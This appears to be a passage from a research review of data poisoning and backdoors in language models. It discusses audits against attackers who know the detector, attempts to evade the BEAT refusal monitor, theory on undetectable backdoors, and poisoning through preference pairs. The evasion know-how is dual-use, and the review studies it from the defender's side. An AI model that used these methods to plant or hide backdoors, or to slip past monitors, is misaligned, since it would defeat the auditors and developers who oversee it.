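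Tests of informed poisoners on text models have mixed results. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tests an audit of instruction-tuned models, which learn from one answer per prompt, against an attacker who knows about the detector. The audit detected seven of the 12 models poisoned to evade it, including the only two that kept an attack success rate of at least 60%. It nearly missed one of those two, for which only four of 90 documents were above the threshold.

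This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because ten of the attacks largely failed even without the defence. The attacker also didn't know the final detection rule, and *Localize-and-Detect* acknowledges that an attacker who knew it might hide the poison better.

*Probe before You Talk* reports several attempts to evade BEAT, the monitor that checks whether an input makes a refusal disappear. Spreading a harmful answer over several turns didn't help the attacker. Another attack made BEAT fail at its usual settings, but examining a longer stretch of each response restored detection. BEAT looks at outputs, so these tests don't show how an activation monitor would perform.

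### An attacker who can alter only preference pairs

An attacker who can alter only preference pairs is weaker than most of those above. A defence that holds against a stronger attacker should also hold against a weaker one under the same conditions. But the weaker attacker may be unable to do what a stronger attacker's evasion requires.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What follows for preference pairs |
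|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, undetectable backdoors | The finished model, or the random numbers used in training | No proof that poisoned pairs can be undetectable |
| Choudhary and colleagues, undetectable backdoors | The weights | The same |
| Christiano and colleagues, successful defences | The whole function, but not the trigger | The defences carry over if the trigger is random and rarely occurs |
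| Christiano and colleagues, impossible defences | The same | No proof that defence is impossible |
| Haselhorst and colleagues, informed attacker | The data and the training procedure | Some evidence that hiding is costly, from one backdoor |

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because spectral defences work against it. But they base this on classifiers, and the same defences have done poorly in the few tests on preference data.

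*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) contains the theory that applies most directly. It covers cases where the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Kaneko extends the result to preference pairs like Rando and Tramèr's by treating every step from the pairs to the final policy as one training procedure.

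Suppose training on $m$ labelled examples produces a model whose backdoor activates on nearly all triggers and hardly any other inputs. Anyone can then predict whether an input is a trigger by checking whether it activates the backdoor, so the training procedure is a way to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with $m$ labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

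Kaneko checked this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training. One secret rule depended on a single position in a list of 16 numbers. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models applied it with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders with the same number of examples learned it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions in a complicated way, both sides stayed at about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

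By this reasoning, a defender with enough examples can work out even a trigger with no fixed wording, such as an angry user asking for help with violence. But an auditor usually has no examples. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a known backdoor's rule from detecting that a backdoor exists.

Defenders can sometimes generate the examples themselves. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the defender searched for strings that produced the attacker's fixed response, and found enough examples to learn triggers made of one or two strings. Triggers of three to eight strings required more examples, and at ten strings the defender usually failed even with 10,000 examples. The defender had to know the attacker's response to run this search, and an auditor might not know it.

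The theorem also does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves. This seems to rule out BadReward, whose altered images blend in with clean features.

No published study appears to have tested activation defences on a text policy against an attacker who knows the defence and can alter only preference pairs. BadReward comes close in one respect, but it concerns images, and its detectors read a frozen encoder instead of the trained policy. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* calculates how many pairs an attacker needs to push a model towards a chosen policy, but doesn't require the attacker to stay hidden.

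It's hard to guess how such a test would turn out. The attacker can't add a hiding objective to the training, as Haselhorst and colleagues' attacker could, and under PPO doesn't write the answers that the policy learns from. But hiding in the dataset may be much easier. In the earlier example with normally distributed margins, an attacker could flip any of 91% of the pairs without crossing the detector's threshold.

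A developer could instead try to limit the damage from poisoned data, whether or not they detect it. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees that limit the damage from attackers who adapt while the model is learning, and applies them to a simple reward model. That model is a linear function of features from a frozen BERT network, trained on numerical ratings of single answers, so the guarantees don't yet cover a fully fine-tuned reward model trained on preference pairs.
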